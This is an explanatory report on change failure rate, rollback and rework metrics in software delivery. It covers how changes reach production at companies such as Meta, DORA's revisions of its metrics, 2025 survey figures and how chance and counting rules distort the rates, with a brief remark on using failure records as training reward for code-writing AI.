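# Change failure rate and rollback metrics in software delivery, and their use as reward for AI-authored changes

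## How a code change reaches production and is undone

Change failure rate and rollback metrics measure how often new software goes wrong once people are using it. Organisations that run websites, banks or phone apps change their code constantly, and some of the changes crash pages, miscalculate bills or expose private data. The change failure rate is the share of releases that need urgent repair, and rollback metrics count how often engineers undo a release. Many software teams judge their work by these figures, usually as standardised by DORA, a research programme now at Google Cloud. The records behind the figures could also be used to train AI systems that write code.

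Each figure is a count of entries in some engineering log. To interpret one, it helps to know how a change gets from a developer to users, and which system records that someone has undone it.

### From an edit to a merge

Software companies keep their source code in a version control system, most commonly Git, which stores every past state of the code and records who changed what. Suppose a developer at an online shop wants to let customers combine two discount vouchers. She edits her own copy of the code and submits the edit as one unit, called a change, which might be a single line or span fifty files. Meta, the company behind Facebook and the source of much of the public evidence on this subject, calls a change a diff, while developers elsewhere call it a pull request or commit. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers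 at Meta submit tens of thousands of diffs every day.

Colleagues then read the change. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine there. The author explains the change and how she tested it, reviewers comment, and she uploads revised versions until somebody accepts the change or she abandons it. Meta now also lets certain low-risk changes, including some from an AI agent, go through on automated checks without a human reviewer.

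Automated tests run alongside the review. A test is a small program that feeds the code a known input and compares the result with the right answer. For example, a €50 basket with a 10% voucher must come to €45. Kotovs and McGinty report in *Scaling Releases* that one change to Meta's web code may pass thousands of such tests before anyone accepts it. Some companies also use a model to score each change for risk, and they hold back the changes with the highest scores.

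Once the change is approved and passes its tests, it merges into the main copy of the code that all developers share (at Meta, it "lands"). It is now in version control but has not reached customers, and the delay before release can matter a good deal. *Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang et al., 2023) describes a widely reported Facebook outage in 2014. Engineers had found the fault and merged a fix two months earlier, but nobody had released a new version of the software since.

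### From a merge to every user

A deployment puts one or more changes into production, the system that real users rely on. Software first turns the merged source code into a runnable package, and a deployment tool then installs the package on the machines that serve users. Meta's tool, Conveyor, runs a fixed series of steps for each service, such as build, test and deploy. In their paper on Conveyor, Grubic and colleagues call every run a release, although many runs never reach users because a test fails or a newer run replaces one that was still waiting.

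A cautious team first deploys a new version as a canary release, which Google's *Canarying Releases* describes as a partial and temporary deployment that engineers evaluate before deciding whether to continue. The machines or users that receive the new version are the canary, and the rest are the control group. Google gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of the requests it receives. If it receives only 5% of traffic, it fails 1% of all requests (0.05 × 0.20), compared with 20% if it were deployed everywhere.

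Because the canary handles only a small share of traffic, its failures may add just 1% to the error rate of the whole service, which is easy to miss on a chart. Engineers therefore plot the canary and the control separately, so that a 20% error rate in the canary stands out against almost none in the control. A surge of visitors or a slow network affects both groups, so it is less likely to be mistaken for a fault in the new code than if engineers compared the service before and after a full deployment.

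Meta's web code goes through three such stages, which Kotovs and McGinty call c1, c2 and c3. Employees get the new version first. It then goes to a small share of production traffic (2%, according to Grubic and colleagues), and the process pauses while software compares that group with users who still have the old version. A large difference in a measure stops the deployment and alerts the engineers responsible for that measure. Otherwise the new version goes out to everyone. Getting from c1 to c3 can take less than three hours, and a change reaches production four and a half hours after it is merged, on average.

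The comparisons at each stage are health checks, which are rules about measurements such as crashes, memory use, error counts or product usage. A rule might fail the deployment if the updated machines use 10% more processor time than those still waiting for the update. Some faults take time to appear, so Conveyor usually waits after each stage before starting the next, a pause engineers call bake time. If a check fails, Conveyor automatically restores the previous version by default.

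### One deployment, many changes

The voucher change may be deployed alone or with other changes. Grubic and colleagues report that 55% of the Meta services that run in containers (self-contained software packages) deploy each change as soon as it passes its tests, and another 42% deploy on a schedule, mostly daily or weekly, with whatever has merged since the last deployment. Meta's web code receives thousands of changes a day and is deployed about ten times a day, so a single deployment contains hundreds of changes.

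Because a deployment can bundle several changes, the failure rate per deployment is a different quantity from the failure rate per change. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes in a month and five are faulty. If it deploys each change separately, five of the 1,000 deployments fail, and both rates are 0.5%. If it bundles the same changes into 50 deployments of 20, the rate per change is still 0.5%, but the rate per deployment is 10% if the five faulty changes are in different deployments and 2% if they are all in one.

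More generally, if every change has the same chance *p* of breaking production, and the changes do not affect one another, a deployment of *n* changes fails with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.5%, the formula gives about 9.5% for a bundle of 20 changes and about 63% for a bundle of 200. Real changes differ in risk and interfere with one another, so the formula is only a guide to how much bundling can change the figure.

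Despite its name, the change failure rate is a rate per deployment. Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, defines it as the share of deployments that need immediate intervention afterwards. Meta's researchers mostly count changes instead. Adams and colleagues, for example, separately count the merged changes that engineers later reverted and the incidents attributable to merged changes. Comparing percentages from two companies therefore means little without knowing what each used as the denominator.

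### Four ways to undo the harm

Suppose the voucher change reaches all customers, and it turns out that two vouchers together can push the price of a basket below zero. The shop's engineers have four remedies.

Engineers can roll back a change, which means returning the running system to an earlier version. The deployment tool reinstalls the previous package, which was already working, so nobody has to understand the fault first. This also removes everything else in the deployment, including repairs that other teams were waiting for. A rollback can also cause new errors. If the new version has been saving orders in a new format, the old version may not be able to read them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains in *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* that its engineers check before every deployment that they could return to the earlier version without disruption. When a Meta service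 moves to a new database, engineers commonly write new data to both the old database and the new one for a time, so that the old code still has the data it needs if they roll back.

A revert changes the source code by adding a new commit, or entry in version control, that cancels an earlier one. Arch Linux's manual page for Git's revert command, *git-revert*, describes it as a way to "reverse the effect of some earlier commits". The revert removes the voucher change and leaves the other changes in place, but customers notice no difference until the next deployment. Some reverts happen before customers could have noticed anything. When a test fails during a web release at Meta and the software traces the failure to a recent commit, it automatically reverts that commit and any related changes to the same feature.

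Engineers do not always distinguish "revert" from "rollback". Grubic and colleagues use "revert" for returning the running system to an earlier version, which this report calls a rollback.

The third remedy is to fix forward, which means leaving the new version running while writing and deploying another change that repairs it. An urgent repair of this kind is called a hotfix. In Google's example of a deployment without a canary, the engineers cannot roll back, so they must find the defect, patch it and deploy again while users are still getting errors, which almost certainly makes the outage longer. Kotovs and McGinty nevertheless describe a high bar for reverting web releases at Meta, because another release is only hours away and stopping the current one for every fault would delay important repairs it contains. Hotfix requests can also multiply. Meta engineers writing for the conference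 series @Scale (2023) give the example of a weekly release with thousands of contributors, in which one person asks for a hotfix, then twenty people do, then a hundred.

The quickest remedy is to switch off the change's feature flag, but this works only if the developer added one in advance. A feature flag is a setting that turns a piece of code on or off without a release. If the developer had written the new voucher rule to apply only while a flag was on, a colleague could now switch the flag off, and the old rule would take over at once with the rest of the deployment untouched. AWS's *Implement change* describes deploying software with the new feature off, so that customers do not see it, and turning it on later, gradually if the team prefers. Product teams at Meta, whose flag system is called Gatekeeper, use flags to limit the damage from faults that appear late in a release.

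The four remedies leave different traces in version control and in the deployment log, the deployment tool's history of what it installed and how each attempt ended.

| Remedy | Version control | Deployment log |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | No entry; the faulty change stays in the main copy | A return to an earlier version |
| Revert | A new commit that cancels the earlier one | The later deployment that carries the revert |
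| Fix forward | A new commit, which may look like any other | A further deployment, often unplanned |
| Feature flag off | Usually no entry | Usually no entry; the flag system may keep its own history |

Searching version control for reverts will therefore miss a rollback unless a developer also removes the faulty change from the main copy. Someone must do this, because the next deployment would otherwise bring the change back. Searching deployment records as well may still miss a change that was turned off with a feature flag. A forward fix appears in version control, but only its description or a link to an incident distinguishes it from routine work.

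### Incidents and their severity

The third system is the incident tracker. An incident is a recorded failure that harms users or the business. None of the four remedies creates an incident by itself, so a person or an alarm has to open one. Engineers can roll back a canary that harmed nobody without filing an incident, or file a serious incident for a fault they later fix with a change that looks ordinary.

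Meta calls its incidents SEVs, short for site events. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) gives the grounds for declaring one: a product's core function is impaired and users have no workaround, many customers send in critical reports of the same issue, or there is an important problem with privacy, security, pricing or billing. Baskets with negative prices would plausibly count as a pricing problem, but a misaligned button on the same page would not.

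Engineers then grade the incident by severity. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) describes the three-level scale Facebook used at the time, from SEV3, the mildest, to SEV1. A SEV2 was the loss of a particular Facebook feature, a regional network problem, or the failure of an internal tool that put the site at risk. A SEV1 was the outage of an entire product or data centre, or trouble across several products at once. The grade reflected the worst point of the incident, and engineers did not lower it as the service recovered.

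Some incidents are caused by hardware failures, network failures or unexpectedly high traffic rather than a code change. Since 2023, DORA's recovery-time measure has separated such outside causes from failed deployments, according to *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026). *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers at Meta who resolve a SEV must also record what triggered it. If the trigger was software, the entry names the change or changes responsible, so researchers can look up the author, the reviewers and the code.

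A record of a failed change is in effect a judgment of a piece of code, which is roughly what one form of AI training requires. In this training, the system produces an output, a person or program scores it with a number called the reward, and the system is adjusted to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. Records of failed changes look attractive as a source of reward because companies already keep them and because they reflect what happened in real use, whereas a test can only check for faults its author thought of.

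## Change failure rate: definition, formula and history

In DORA's change failure rate (also written "change fail rate"), a deployment counts as failed if it needs immediate intervention, which according to Harvey, who leads DORA, is likely to be a rollback or a hotfix. The formula is:

change failure rate = failed deployments ÷ all deployments

If the online shop makes 40 deployments in a month and 3 of them fail, its change failure rate is 3/40, or 7.5%. The same records can give quite different rates, depending on what the shop counts as a deployment and what it counts as a failure.

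### What to count

Three of the shop's 40 deployments may have only repaired the three that failed. Repairs are deployments that can also fail, and Harvey's definition makes no exception for them, so 7.5% fits it better than a rate that excludes them. Excluding them is still reasonable, because the result, 3/37 or 8.1%, is the share of planned deployments that went wrong.

The gap between the two methods grows with the number of failures. If each failure leads to exactly one repair and no repair fails, a team with a rate of *r* when it counts repairs as deployments has a rate of *r*/(1 − *r*) when it excludes them. A rate of 30% becomes 43%, and 50% becomes 100%, so a team that counts repairs could report a change failure rate of 50% even if every planned deployment failed.

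Many teams leave these choices to a tool. Apache DevLake's *DORA* documents the method of one open-source program, which collects records from deployment tools and incident trackers. The program divides the number of deployments that led to at least one incident by the total number of deployments, so a team with two such deployments out of five has a rate of 40%. A deployment that led to three incidents still counts once. Repairs stay in the denominator because the database query includes every production deployment that the deployment tool marked as successful, which means only that the installation finished. If an installation stops halfway and takes the site down, the deployment appears in neither count.

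DevLake also has a rule for pipelines, the automated series of steps that build, test and deploy a change. When one pipeline run deploys several commits, GitLab and Bitbucket, two services that host code and run pipelines, may record several deployments. DevLake counts these as one deployment, dated to when the last of them finished. If the shop's 40 recorded deployments came from 20 pipeline runs, two from each, and the three failures happened in different runs, this rule raises its rate from 3/40, or 7.5%, to 3/20, or 15%.

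The numerator leaves even more room for choice. DevLake's documentation describes failures as incidents, rollbacks or any other production failure, but the query counts only deployments linked to an incident, so a rollback without one does not add to the failure rate. The team decides which tickets in its tracker count as incidents, and the rate will be much higher if it includes every bug report than if it includes only outages. Datadog's *DORA Metrics*, the documentation of a commercial monitoring product, stays closer to DORA's wording and defines failures as deployments that "fail and require immediate intervention". An engineer who rolls back a bad canary has arguably intervened, even if nobody filed an incident.

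When DevLake calculates a monthly rate, it assigns each failure to the month of the deployment, not the month of the incident. If the shop deploys a faulty tax calculation on 28 June and discovers it on 9 July, June's rate goes up. The most recent month's rate is therefore provisional and tends to rise as more failures are discovered.

A company with many services must also decide whether to combine their change failure rates. Harvey recommends measuring one application or service at a time and warns against blending figures across teams. A combined rate can fall even when no service has become more reliable. Suppose the shop's website has 100 deployments in a month, of which 2 fail, and its payment system has 10, of which 3 fail. The separate rates are 2% and 30%, and the combined rate is 5/110, or 4.5%. If the website team deploys twice as often the next month with the same 2% rate, and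 the payment system's figures stay the same, the combined rate falls to 7/210, or 3.3%.

### How DORA revised its metrics

Change failure rate became an industry standard through a series of surveys, and DORA has changed the measure's place among the other metrics several times. The work began as the State of DevOps research, on which Gene Kim, Nicole Forsgren and Jez Humble collaborated in 2013. DevOps is the practice of having developers share responsibility for releases with the operations staff who keep the software running. DORA originally stood for DevOps Research and Assessment, according to *DORA 2025* (2025), a review of the programme by the analyst firm RedMonk.

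For their 2014 study, the researchers wanted to know whether good "IT performance" went along with good performance by the organisation as a whole, so they needed a way to measure IT performance. They tried four variables:

- deployment frequency;
- lead time for changes, which is the time from committing a change to having it in production;
- mean time to recover from a failure;
- change failure rate.

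The researchers treated IT performance as a latent construct, a quality that can't be observed directly but influences several things that can be measured. If a single quality influenced all four variables, teams that did well on one should usually do well on the others. This held for the first three. Harvey recounts that the change failure rate did not correlate significantly with them, so the researchers left it out of the 2014 definition of IT performance.

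In 2015 DORA divided the four metrics into two pairs. Deployment frequency and lead time measured throughput, or how quickly changes get to production, while recovery time and change failure rate measured stability. It found that high performers did well on both, contrary to the belief that teams must sacrifice one for the other. *The DORA 4 key metrics become 5* (Fenton, 2025) gives a plausible explanation, which is that teams have to automate deployments to deploy often, and automated deployments are also more repeatable and less prone to error than manual ones. But a correlation across teams does not guarantee that a particular team can speed up without causing more failures.

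The new grouping included the change failure rate in the model, but the metric still did not track the others. RedMonk points out that in 2016 DORA's medium performers had a worse change failure rate than its low performers. In 2024, DORA still described the metric as a long-standing "outlier".

Meanwhile, DORA had started to measure how well teams ran their software after delivering it. It added availability in 2018 and broadened this in 2021 to reliability, which also covers latency (how long users wait for a response), performance and scalability. The 2021 report presented reliability as the "fifth metric". Harvey now calls that inaccurate because reliability concerns the operation of software, not its delivery. An older article that lists five DORA metrics may therefore include reliability instead of the current fifth metric.

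In its 2023 revision, DORA replaced mean time to recover with failed deployment recovery time, which excludes outages with outside causes, such as data centre failures. Suppose the shop repairs a faulty deployment in one hour and, in the same quarter, has a nine-hour power failure at its data centre. Its mean time to recover is five hours, mostly because of the power failure, which is unrelated to how it delivers software. Its failed deployment recovery time is one hour, because only the faulty deployment counts. Harvey notes that the narrower measure also fitted better statistically with the other delivery metrics.

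In 2024, DORA's researchers suspected that change failure rate, the outlier, was a proxy for the amount of rework a team has to do, which they had not yet measured. They tested this by asking about rework directly, which produced a fifth metric, deployment rework rate. They grouped the two metrics under instability and moved recovery time to throughput. Fenton explains that recovery time moved because a team with a short lead time can send a repair through its normal process quickly, so recovery speed depends largely on delivery speed. A team whose deployments often fail but which recovers within minutes now scores well on throughput and badly on instability, whereas the old stability category would have combined its good recovery time with its bad failure rate.

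The group containing the two failure measures was also renamed from stability to instability. Fenton compares it to taking a patient's temperature, which can reveal illness but can't prove health. A high failure rate indicates a problem, but a low one does not rule out faults that neither measure detects. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that the programme officially went from four metrics to five in 2025.

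| Year | Revision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Change failure rate left out of "IT performance" | It did not correlate significantly with the other three metrics |
| 2015 | Change failure rate and recovery time grouped as stability | DORA adopted a model with two dimensions, throughput and stability |
| 2023 | Recovery time limited to failures that follow a change | Outside causes such as data centre outages had distorted it |
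| 2024 | Rework rate added; recovery time moved to throughput | Change failure rate seemed to be a proxy for rework |

### Deployment rework rate

The deployment rework rate is the share of deployments that were unplanned and made because of an incident in production:

deployment rework rate = unplanned repair deployments ÷ all deployments

In Fenton's example, a team deploys ten times and three of the deployments are unplanned repairs, so its rework rate is 30%.

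The change failure rate is the share of deployments that cause failures, and the rework rate is the share that are unplanned fixes for incidents. The two would be equal if every failure led to exactly one unplanned fix in the same period. In the shop's month, three of the 40 deployments failed. Engineers repaired two with hotfixes. They rolled back the third and put the corrected code into the next scheduled deployment, which created no rework (assuming the shop's tool does not log the rollback as a deployment). Four other unplanned deployments that month fixed incidents caused by bugs that had been in the software since the previous year. The shop's change failure rate is still 3/40, or 7.5%, but its rework rate is 6/40, or 15%.

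The rework rate therefore reflects faults that took a long time to appear, which a team might never trace to a particular deployment. But a team that always rolls back or switches off a feature flag, then waits for the next scheduled deployment, would have a rework rate of zero however often its deployments failed. In general, RedMonk expects teams to have more unplanned deployments than outright failures.

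### What teams reported in 2025

DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals between 13 June and 21 July 2025 and published their answers in *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). Respondents estimated their change failure rates, so the figures do not come from deployment logs. Their answers were distributed as follows.

| Rate | Change failure rate (% of respondents) | Rework rate (% of respondents) |
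|---|---|---|
| 0–2% | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| 2–4% | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| 4–8% | 19.6 | 13.7 |
| 8–16% | 26.0 | 26.1 |
| 16–32% | 19.5 | 24.7 |
| 32–64% | 12.5 | 15.4 |
| Over 64% | 5.9 | 7.3 |

The median answer for both measures lies between 8% and 16%. Rework rates are higher overall, as RedMonk would expect. About 47% of respondents put theirs above 16%, compared with 38% for the change failure rate. Change failure rates vary widely, with roughly one respondent in six reporting 4% or less and a slightly larger share reporting more than 32%.

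Of the respondents, 21.3% said they generally restore service in less than an hour after a failed change, and another 35.3% said in less than a day. A further 28% take between a day and a week, and the remaining 15% or so take longer, including 1% who take more than six months.

The wording of the survey questions makes the results harder to compare with a rate calculated from logs. DORA defines the change failure rate per deployment, but it asked respondents what percentage of "changes to production or releases to users" led to degraded service and then required remediation. A respondent whose team bundles many changes into each release could reasonably have answered for either the changes or the releases. The question also left out the word "immediate", so a fault that slightly degraded the service and was repaired a week later would count. For the rework rate, DORA asked about unplanned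 deployments that addressed a "user-facing bug", which covers more than the incidents in the formal definition.

The choice of denominator can change a team's band in the table. At 7.5%, the shop is in the 4–8% band, and 36% of respondents are in that band or a better one. If it leaves its three repairs out of the denominator, its rate is 8.1%, which puts it in the next band, where the largest group of respondents falls.

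Secondary accounts of these figures are not always reliable. *What are the 2025 benchmarks for the key DORA metrics?*, a newsletter article from Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, puts the share of teams with a failure rate above 16% at 39.5%, when DORA's figures give about 38%. More seriously, it gives 56.5% as the share of teams that need between a day and a week to recover, but that is DORA's cumulative figure for teams that recover in less than a day. It also gives 7.3% as the share of teams with a rework rate below 2%, when that is actually the share with a rate above 64%. The errata that DORA (2025) published for the report do not correct any of these numbers.

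The 2025 figures may remain the most recent for some time because Google has decided to stop running the annual survey. Coelho (2026) discusses the decision with a journalist who reported on it in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*. The survey questions are still public, so another organisation could repeat the survey.

### Why there is no current "elite" threshold

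Many web pages disagree about how low a team's change failure rate must be for the team to count as "elite". The label comes from DORA's earlier reports, which sorted respondents into low, medium, high and elite performers. According to RedMonk, DORA formed these tiers using cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups respondents with similar answers, and then described each group. It never set fixed thresholds, and the groups changed every year because the answers did. Many companies nevertheless used the descriptions as a scorecard.

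Apache DevLake lets users choose between the 2021 and 2023 performance tiers, and a tier label means little without its year. In the 2021 figures, elite performers had a change failure rate of 0–15%, and the high, medium and low groups all had the same range, 16–30%, so the metric evidently could not separate those three. In the 2023 figures, the four groups had rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 64%. Because these are group figures with large gaps between them, Apache DevLake set its own boundaries. A team with a rate of 12% is "elite" under the 2021 tiers and "medium" under the 2023 tiers, and a team with a rate of 18% goes from "high" to "low".

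Neither set of tiers is much help in judging how a team compares with the 2025 respondents. About 62% of them reported a change failure rate of 16% or lower, so a majority would have met or come close to the 2021 elite standard. A rate of 12% was in the most common band, regardless of its tier.

In 2025 DORA dropped the four tiers. It now publishes the range of answers for each metric separately, as in the table above, so a team can be near the top for recovery time and near the bottom for failures. This suits change failure rate, which often hasn't risen and fallen with the other metrics. DORA says it looks beyond the delivery metrics because they record outcomes without explaining them. A team might deploy rarely because its code is hard to change, because approvals take weeks or because its members are exhausted, and each problem needs a different remedy.

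DORA therefore also sorted respondents into seven profiles, using eight measures that include throughput, instability, burnout, friction at work and product quality. Two of the profiles show why a failure rate is not enough to diagnose a team. The "legacy bottleneck" group, with 11% of respondents, has unstable software, poor product performance and high burnout. The "high impact, low cadence" group, with 7%, is also highly unstable, but its members report strong products and little friction. The old tiers did not capture such differences. RedMonk doubts that companies can use the profiles, since measures such as burnout and valuable work are subjective and employees may not answer their employer honestly. It also expects the profiles to change from year to year, as the tiers did.

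DORA recommends that teams wanting a benchmark compare an application with its own past performance. This avoids most problems with definitions if the team keeps its counting rules the same. A team that has always included repairs in its denominator can track its failure rate from quarter to quarter without knowing what other companies include. But if it installs a tool that merges deployments from the same pipeline run, its rate could suddenly double, and it would have to recalculate earlier figures to tell whether anything had gone wrong.

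## What the change failure rate captures and misses

A team can calculate its change failure rate consistently and still misread it. The rate measures how often changes need urgent repairs, but many people who quote it want to know how much new code harms users.

The change failure rate would measure harm only if failed deployments did roughly equal damage and someone noticed every harmful deployment soon enough to affect the figures that people act on. Engineers would also have to identify the change that caused each failure, which is often hard, and the team would need enough deployments that luck did not dominate the result.

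### Failures of very different sizes

Suppose four of the online shop's 40 deployments in March each break its search box for two minutes before an automatic rollback. The change failure rate is 10%, and customers lose the search box for eight minutes in total. In April, one of 40 deployments takes the checkout offline for two days. The change failure rate falls to 2.5%, but the total time a feature is broken rises from 8 minutes to 2,880.

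The total harm from deployments depends on three quantities:

harm = number of deployments × change failure rate × average harm per failed deployment

The change failure rate is the share of deployments that cause a failure, so the number of failures also depends on how often a team deploys. At a rate of 5%, a team that deploys 40 times a month has two failures on average, and a team that deploys 400 times has 20.

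DORA's recovery time would at least distinguish a two-minute recovery from a two-day one, but duration is a poor guide to severity. Great Circle (2026), an incident management consultancy, compares six hours of slow but usable pages with a one-hour total outage. By duration, the slow pages are the worse incident. The largest collection of evidence on this point comes from VOID (2022), a database that then held nearly 10,000 public incident reports from close to 600 organisations. Researchers at VOID found no correlation between an incident's duration and its severity. Companies choose which incidents to publish, so their private records might show a different pattern.

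A company that grades its incidents, as Meta does, could weight each failure by its grade. It would then have to decide how many SEV3s are as bad as one SEV1, and the result would depend heavily on that choice.

### Harm that nobody records

Some faults do damage without setting off an alarm. If a new version of the shop's software saves the wrong delivery address for one order in 500, no page crashes and the error charts stay flat. The deployment counts as a success until somebody connects it with the missing parcels.

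If false alarms are rare, the rate a team reports is roughly the true rate multiplied by the share of harmful deployments it detects. Suppose 8% of the shop's deployments harm users and the shop notices half of the harmful ones, so it reports 4%. It then improves its tests and its monitoring. Now 6% of deployments harm users, and the shop notices 90% of those, so it reports 5.4%. The reported rate has risen by more than a third even though the true rate has fallen by a quarter.

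An essay from Great Circle describes the same pattern in incident counts. Companies that invest in handling incidents often see the count rise within months, because engineers start to declare problems they used to fix quietly. The essay offers no data and its author sells such improvements, but the mechanism is plausible for any failure rate that a team calculates from its incident tracker. An article from USENIX, a computing professionals' association, describes teams' definitions of an incident as local and "negotiated".

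The change failure rate also misses harm that is known but too mild to count as a failure. *Measuring Software Delivery Performance Using the Four Key Metrics of DevOps* (Sallin, Kropp and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical team that stops running regression tests (tests that old features still work) on the less important parts of its system. The team gets faster, but its users encounter more bugs. If none of the bugs needs urgent repair, the change failure rate does not change.

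The rate can also fail to reflect an improvement. A team that introduces canary releases could do less harm yet report the same rate as before, if it counts the rollback of a bad canary as a failure.

### Faults that surface late

Code that the shop deploys in March might not run until the accounts close on 31 December. If it fails then, March's true failure rate was higher than the shop's managers thought when they discussed that month. A team that looks for failures only in the days after a deployment will not count this failure.

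The size of the error depends on how quickly failures appear. Suppose the true rate is 5%, and 60% of failures appear within a week, another 20% within a month and the rest later. A team that stops counting after a week will report 3%, and one that stops after a month will report 4%. Waiting longer gives a more complete figure but delays it, and each deployment made in the meantime is another possible cause of any failure that appears.

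Some delayed harm is not caused by any single deployment. Sallin and colleagues describe a team that stops tidying its code. At first the team delivers faster and its software is as stable as before, but in the medium to long term the neglected code slows the team down and makes the software less stable.

DORA's deployment rework rate captures some of the failures that the change failure rate misses because they surface late, and *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) predicts that hidden flaws in AI-generated code will appear there. But a fault counts toward the rework rate only after someone finds it and makes an unplanned deployment to fix it, so the wrong delivery addresses would stay out of both metrics until then.

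### How much a monthly rate varies by chance

Even if the shop recorded every harmful deployment at once, its monthly rate would go up and down by luck. If each deployment fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of exactly *k* failures in *n* deployments is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* deployments out of *n*. For a team with a true rate of 5% and 40 deployments a month, the probability of a month without failures is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The full range of results looks like this:

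| Failures in the month | Reported rate | Share of months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12.9% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 27.1% |
| 2 | 5% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 18.5% |
| 4 | 10% | 9.0% |
| 5 or more | 12.5% or more | 4.8% |

The team's reported rate matches its true rate in little more than a quarter of months. Even if nothing about its work changes, over a year it has an 81% chance of at least one month at 0% and a 45% chance of at least one at 12.5% or more. Among DORA's 2025 respondents, a rate of 0% would put the team in the best band, and a rate of 12.5% would put it in the most common one. A month without failures is also weak evidence of a low rate, because a team with a true rate of 7.2% would still have one about every twenty months.

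Rankings of teams are even less reliable, because both teams' reported rates vary by chance. Suppose a second team also deploys 40 times a month, with a true failure rate of 10%, twice the first team's. In about a quarter of months, the first team's reported rate will still be as high as the second's or higher.

Counting over a longer period makes the reported rate more precise, but slowly. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the reported and the true rate, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a true rate of 5%, it is 3.4 percentage points for one month's 40 deployments and 1 point for a year's 480. If a new testing method cut the team's true rate from 5% to 2.5%, the team would need about 900 deployments before the switch and 900 after to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. That is nearly two years of records on each side.

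These figures are probably optimistic because failures tend to cluster, for example when several deployments in a row include the same faulty library. Clustering makes monthly rates vary more than the formula predicts.

Published work on noise in incident metrics has mostly studied recovery times. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report for Google, Davidovič used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random samples thousands of times to show how much a result can vary by chance. The data came from three companies that each had between 103 and 609 incidents in 2019, according to Nash's slides, *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022). Davidovič drew two samples of incidents, shortened every incident in one sample by 10% and compared the averages. The average recovery time did not reliably show the improvement, and it often appeared to improve when nothing had changed.

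Benninghoff (2025), in *Measuring Incident Duration*, used simulated incidents to estimate how many are needed to detect an improvement in duration. A typical simulated incident lasted about 70 minutes, but one in twenty lasted more than nine hours. With 100 incidents before and 100 after, a statistical test detected a 10% improvement only 9% of the time. The detection rate rose to 47% with 1,000 incidents on each side and 96% with 4,000. A company with 100 incidents a year would need 80 years to collect those 8,000 incidents. Large improvements are much easier to detect. When Benninghoff halved the durations, the test succeeded 97% of the time with 100 incidents on each side.

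In *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, Nash repeated the 10% test with durations from real incident reports. Only a company with thousands of incidents came close to a usable result, and even its average was sometimes wrong.

These results do not carry over directly to the change failure rate, because a few very long incidents can distort an average duration, whereas a failed deployment adds the same amount to the failure rate however long the failure lasts. But both metrics are based on few events. According to InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations*, Davidovič concluded that incident counts cannot reliably show improvement either. *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, by the Datadog engineers de Vesine and Luck (2025), likewise warns that raw counts of such infrequent events produce "spurious insights".

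For a team of ordinary size, a single month's change failure rate is little more than a reason to look at the individual failures. A year's rate can support a rough comparison, ideally reported with a range, such as "5%, probably between 3% and 7%" after 480 deployments.

### Survey answers and automatic records

Researchers can calculate the failure rate from telemetry instead of using DORA's survey estimates. Telemetry is the set of records that deployment tools, incident trackers and version control produce automatically. It does not depend on anyone's memory, but researchers must first decide which records count as failures.

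Sallin and colleagues searched the web for ways to automate DORA's metrics and kept 16 articles. Nine of them defined the change failure rate, and between them they proposed five methods:

- the percentage of releases that a "fix release" followed;
- the number of hotfixes in commit messages;
- failures that monitoring detected, divided by deployments;
- deployments that the team marked as failed by hand;
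- rollbacks divided by deployments.

The change failure rate depends heavily on how the shop counts failures. In one month, it made 40 deployments and had three failures, one rollback and six hotfixes. Counting rollbacks gives a rate of 2.5%, marking failures by hand gives 7.5%, and counting releases followed by a hotfix could give as much as 15%.

Sallin and colleagues ran their own trial with a ten-person team building parcel-sorting software at Swiss Post. Their program collected deployments automatically, but people marked failures in a web form. The researchers reasoned that a capable team would often repair a bad deployment immediately, without opening an incident, and that an automatic rollback might never appear in the incident tracker. After three weeks, the six team members who answered a questionnaire broadly accepted the metrics as valid but doubted that the stability metrics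 would reveal a team trading quality for speed. The trial was too small and short to test whether they were right.

In *A Framework for Automating the Measurement of DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) Metrics*, Wilkes, Milani and Storey (2023) calculated throughput and stability for 304 popular open-source repositories. Many such projects are libraries that other programmers build into their own software, so they have no single production system to monitor, and the researchers had to define metrics that didn't depend on the type of deployment. They found the results most informative as trends within one project, especially where a sharp change coincided with a major event in its history. They also recommended adding bug severity where projects record it.

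Figures from repository data are stand-ins for DORA's metrics. Ahmad (2026), in *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Capability Tracking*, notes that the repository data do not show what happened in production. Ahmad also does not count a failed build as a failed change, because a build can fail before any user receives the code.

In *Fully Automated DORA Metrics Measurement for Continuous Improvement*, Rüegger and colleagues (2024) measured 37 microservices for four weeks. Microservices are small programs that teams deploy separately and that together form a larger system. The software calculated every metric from the companies' tools, with no manual entries, and reported figures for each microservice in real time. Surveys usually describe a whole team at long intervals, so they can hide one unreliable service among several good ones. But each service's rate is based on fewer deployments than a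 whole team's, so one failure changes it more. If a service has ten deployments in four weeks, a single failure raises its rate from 0% to 10%.

None of this establishes how closely people's estimates match their own logs. Ahmad had no dataset that joined validated surveys with deployment and incident records, so he tested a method for combining the two on simulated organisations. The simulated surveys overstated each organisation's technical ability by a fairly constant amount. A model that estimated this bias measured true ability more accurately than a moving average did (a typical error of 0.126 versus 0.145), but it forecast incidents hardly any better. Ahmad points out that telemetry can mislead too. For instance, if a data source stops working during a difficult period, a dashboard might show no failures when there were many.

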